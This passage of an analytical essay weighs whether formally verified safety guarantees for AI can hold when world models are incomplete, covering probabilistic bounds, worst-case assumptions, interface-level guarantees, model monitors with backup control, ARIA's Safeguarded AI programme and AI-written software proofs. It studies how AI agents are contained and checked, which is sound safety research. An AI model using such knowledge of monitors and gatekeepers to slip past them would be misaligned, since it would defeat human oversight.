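The "big world hypothesis" of Javed and Sutton gives a more general reason to doubt that the list can be complete. It holds that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent everything relevant and has to rely on approximations. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which an agent is constrained whatever its capacity, because it is part of the environment. This is easy to see if the world contains other agents of the same size, since no agent could hold a full copy of all the others.

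The hypothesis supports the second premise, but it concerns how well agents can learn and act. A bound over every policy doesn't require the agent to know the full state, so such a bound can still exist for a small agent in a big world. The harder problem is that an agent in a big world does best by continually adapting, which leaves no fixed policy to verify. Either a proof must cover every policy the agent might learn, or a verifier must check each output before it takes effect, as in many versions of guaranteed safe AI.

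### What an incomplete list rules out

The conclusion depends on what counts as knowing that a guarantee applies. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers testing, which also has hidden assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions behind a particular proof are true.

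They also suggest replacing knowledge with a probability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of the policy becoming unsafe, ε can be at most about one in 2,000 over 20 steps, or one in 100 million over a million steps.

If engineers can observe the model's errors, they can estimate ε from data. By the 3/n rule, about 6,000 independent steps without an error would support an ε of 0.0005, and about 300 million would support the smaller figure. But those steps must come from the conditions in which the agent will work. If a variable has never affected the recorded data, ε is somebody's judgement. The resulting number may be a reasonable basis for a decision, but it is not a sound bound.

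Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated harmful plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a guarantee is harder to achieve because it has to cover every route to harm, while a harmful plan needs only one that works. The AI's knowledge might also be useless to a verifier if nobody can extract it from the network. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

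### Assuming the worst

To avoid predicting human behaviour, they propose including a set of possible behaviours in the world model and having the verifier check the specification against all of them, without assigning probabilities. The cap on obstacles' speed works the same way. This approach needs no data on how often people do something unusual, and the guarantee holds even if someone deliberately tries to cause a failure, provided that their behaviour is in the set.

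A guarantee that covers a large set of possibilities can rule out every useful action. Suppose a kitchen robot takes half a second to stop, and people may walk at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. A person can cover a metre before the robot stops, so the robot may move only if everyone is at least a metre plus its own stopping distance away. If people may run at 6 metres per second, they can cover 3 metres in that time, and in many kitchens the robot could never move while someone was there. If any unfamiliar object might also break or catch fire when touched, the robot can't tidy up either. Shields in the earlier experiments often got stuck even on small grids with a complete list of states.

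Engineers have to leave some possibilities out, but in an open-ended setting they don't know enough to decide which ones. Assuming the worst case works best where physical limits keep the set of possibilities small.

### Restricting the agent or its interface

A more practical reply is to keep the agent out of open-ended settings. A fenced warehouse robot meets fewer kinds of object than a household robot. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a full specification for a set of listed scenarios and a smaller core specification for everything else. Such restrictions can make a proof credible, but anyone who relies on them concedes the sceptic's conclusion about the settings the agent is kept out of. The restrictions also cost money. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that verified tools could not compete as a replacement for generally capable AI.

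An engineer can also guarantee only what passes through an agent's interface, without guaranteeing outcomes. CaMeL does this for tool calls. Dalrymple and colleagues list other examples, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in a permitted location or for a limited time. Guaranteeing these properties requires a correct model of a device, which is much smaller than a model of the world.

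The two kinds of guarantee are easily confused, as a dispute about DNA synthesis shows. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on whole human bodies for years. In a comment published with the essay, a reader calls this a straw man, because a machine need only refuse to make certain pathogens. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests, in separate passages, both synthesizers that provably cannot make particular pathogens and a bound on the risk that a sequence has harmful applications of any kind.

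Dickson's objection is strong against the broad proposal and hardly affects the narrow one, because a machine can compare each order with a list without any model of the human body. But the guarantee doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, so there is still a question of whether the specification is complete.

Even the narrow guarantee applies only if the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. A buyer cannot easily rule out a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, so Dickson expects such proofs to require continual physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building systems from simple verified parts, with a protocol that reveals tampering. Inspecting a device is still easier than listing everything it might encounter.

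### Weighing many world models

When no single model of the world is certain to be correct, a planner can keep many and weight each by how well it explains the data. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Bengio to train a neural network that estimates the probability of each theory of the world. With more training, the estimates should approach the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, and training can continue while the system is in use. A verifier can then calculate the average probability of harm across the theories or, more cautiously, reject any action that would be dangerous if some plausible theory were true.

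Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.98 and predicts that an action causes harm with probability 0.001, while another has a probability of 0.02 and predicts harm with probability 0.2. The weighted average probability of harm is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.2, or about 0.005, so the action is within a 1% limit. The more cautious rule would reject the action if a theory with probability 0.02 counts as plausible. Using both theories is more informative than using a single model, which would probably have left out the second theory.

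However, the true theory may be missing from the set, in which case its probability is zero and no amount of data can raise it. The planner could reserve 1% of the probability for theories that nobody has thought of. If it assumes the worst about them, the probability of harm for this action rises to about 0.015, and the same reserve would push every action above the 1% limit. If it makes a milder assumption, the result depends on a guess about what those theories would predict.

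In principle, the set could include every theory a computer program can express, so that none starts with zero probability. The probabilities then can't be calculated exactly, and the guarantee depends on how good the approximation is. Data also can't distinguish between two theories that differ only in situations that have never occurred, such as the right-hand corridor for a robot that has always turned left, so their relative probabilities depend on the planner's initial assumptions. Still, an agent that accounts for this uncertainty can avoid the corridor or ask someone, while an agent with one fitted model has no reason to.

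### Retreating when the model fails

As a second safeguard, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a model monitor that checks for signs that the system's world model is inaccurate and hands control to a trustworthy backup if it finds any. They add that switching off is not always safe, for example in a moving car. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must stop or enter a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A proof then has to cover less time, so errors in the model have fewer steps in which to occur.

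The backup behavior needs its own guarantee, because hidden state can make it dangerous too. In San Francisco, for example, a Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

Some systems, such as an aircraft that loses its only engine over a city, have no safe action once something has gone wrong. Engineers can require the agent to avoid any situation without a known way out. A shield that looks ahead already does this, but it relies on the model to identify those situations. The defence is therefore strongest where one simple action, such as stopping a slow warehouse robot, is safe under nearly all conditions.

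### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is a programme by ARIA, a UK government agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple launched the programme and remains its technical adviser. The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in fields such as energy and supply chains, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

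The programme has since moved towards software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so there was less need to develop specialised AI. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled the next round of projects on physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

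ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59 million, according to its web page, of which £22 million goes to eight new projects on proofs for software and hardware. The aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The tools are still under development, and the programme ends in late 2027. Its main published result in a physical field comes from a team that interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. The page reports no finished physical system with a safety guarantee.

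This is weak evidence that such guarantees are impossible, because ARIA cancelled the next round before teams could try. Its stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. But complete models are also easiest to obtain in the new focus area. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later goals. For fields with uncertain causes, such as climate science and epidemiology, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. It also treats one of Dickson's objections as an open problem, namely how an outsider can be sure that a proof concerns the system in question.

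### Proofs written by AI

AI has meanwhile made it much easier to prove properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that has historically taken experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library.

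Nobody has to read all those lines. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so a language model can produce nonsense along the way without doing harm. People do have to read the statement being proved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement covers 239 test programs and says that each one, given any input under 64 megabytes, exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check. The proof models the computer as a RISC-V processor running Linux.

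This guarantee covers inputs from an open-ended world. Anyone may send a file for any purpose, but the proof can cover every possible file because each is a string of bytes of limited length. It cannot cover everything a file might mean or everything a person might do after opening it.

When proofs take less work to produce, the model can also include more of the real system. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a Linux process from start to finish as it runs a program on an x86 processor. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V and much more common. Because the proof concerns the final machine code, a bug in the compiler cannot invalidate it. Proofs like this one also cover more of the surrounding code, where most of the bugs in the verified distributed systems were.

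### Whether cheaper proof helps with the world

One answer is that making proofs easier to produce helps a great deal, even if the model of the world is the main difficulty. Engineers simplify models partly because proofs take so much work. With easier proofs, they can include more variables, allow wider ranges, check many candidate models and redo the proof whenever someone discovers a missing condition. They can also verify the monitors and backup controllers that the other replies depend on.

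AI can also help write the models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as readable programs, propose specifications and look for cases where two specifications differ. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to translate a software kit into formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and timing errors, because the translation forced Claude to reason explicitly about the code's assumptions.

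The opposite answer is that proof was never the main obstacle. If there is a 5% chance that a model omits something important and, independently, a 1% chance that the proof contains a mistake, the probability that the guarantee is unfounded is about 6%. Perfect proofs would reduce this only to 5%. The proof in the two-door game, for example, was already correct. Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems but saw little evidence that it would help as much with modelling and measurement. The software proofs confirm that AI can help with proving theorems, but they don't test how much it helps with the other two tasks.

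People who work on verification increasingly find the difficulty in specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, write that the bottleneck has moved to these tasks. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions, and part of the ARIA programme is meant to help people examine them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes the match between the verified model and the real system among its criteria for judging a proof.

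Each answer is right about a different kind of hidden state. When the missing variable is in software, AI can search the code for it and then redo the proof. The highway simulator's reference speed was one such variable, though researchers had to find it by hand. On a real street, engineers have to find missing variables by observation, which can take a long time when the relevant conditions are rare, even if proofs become easier to produce.
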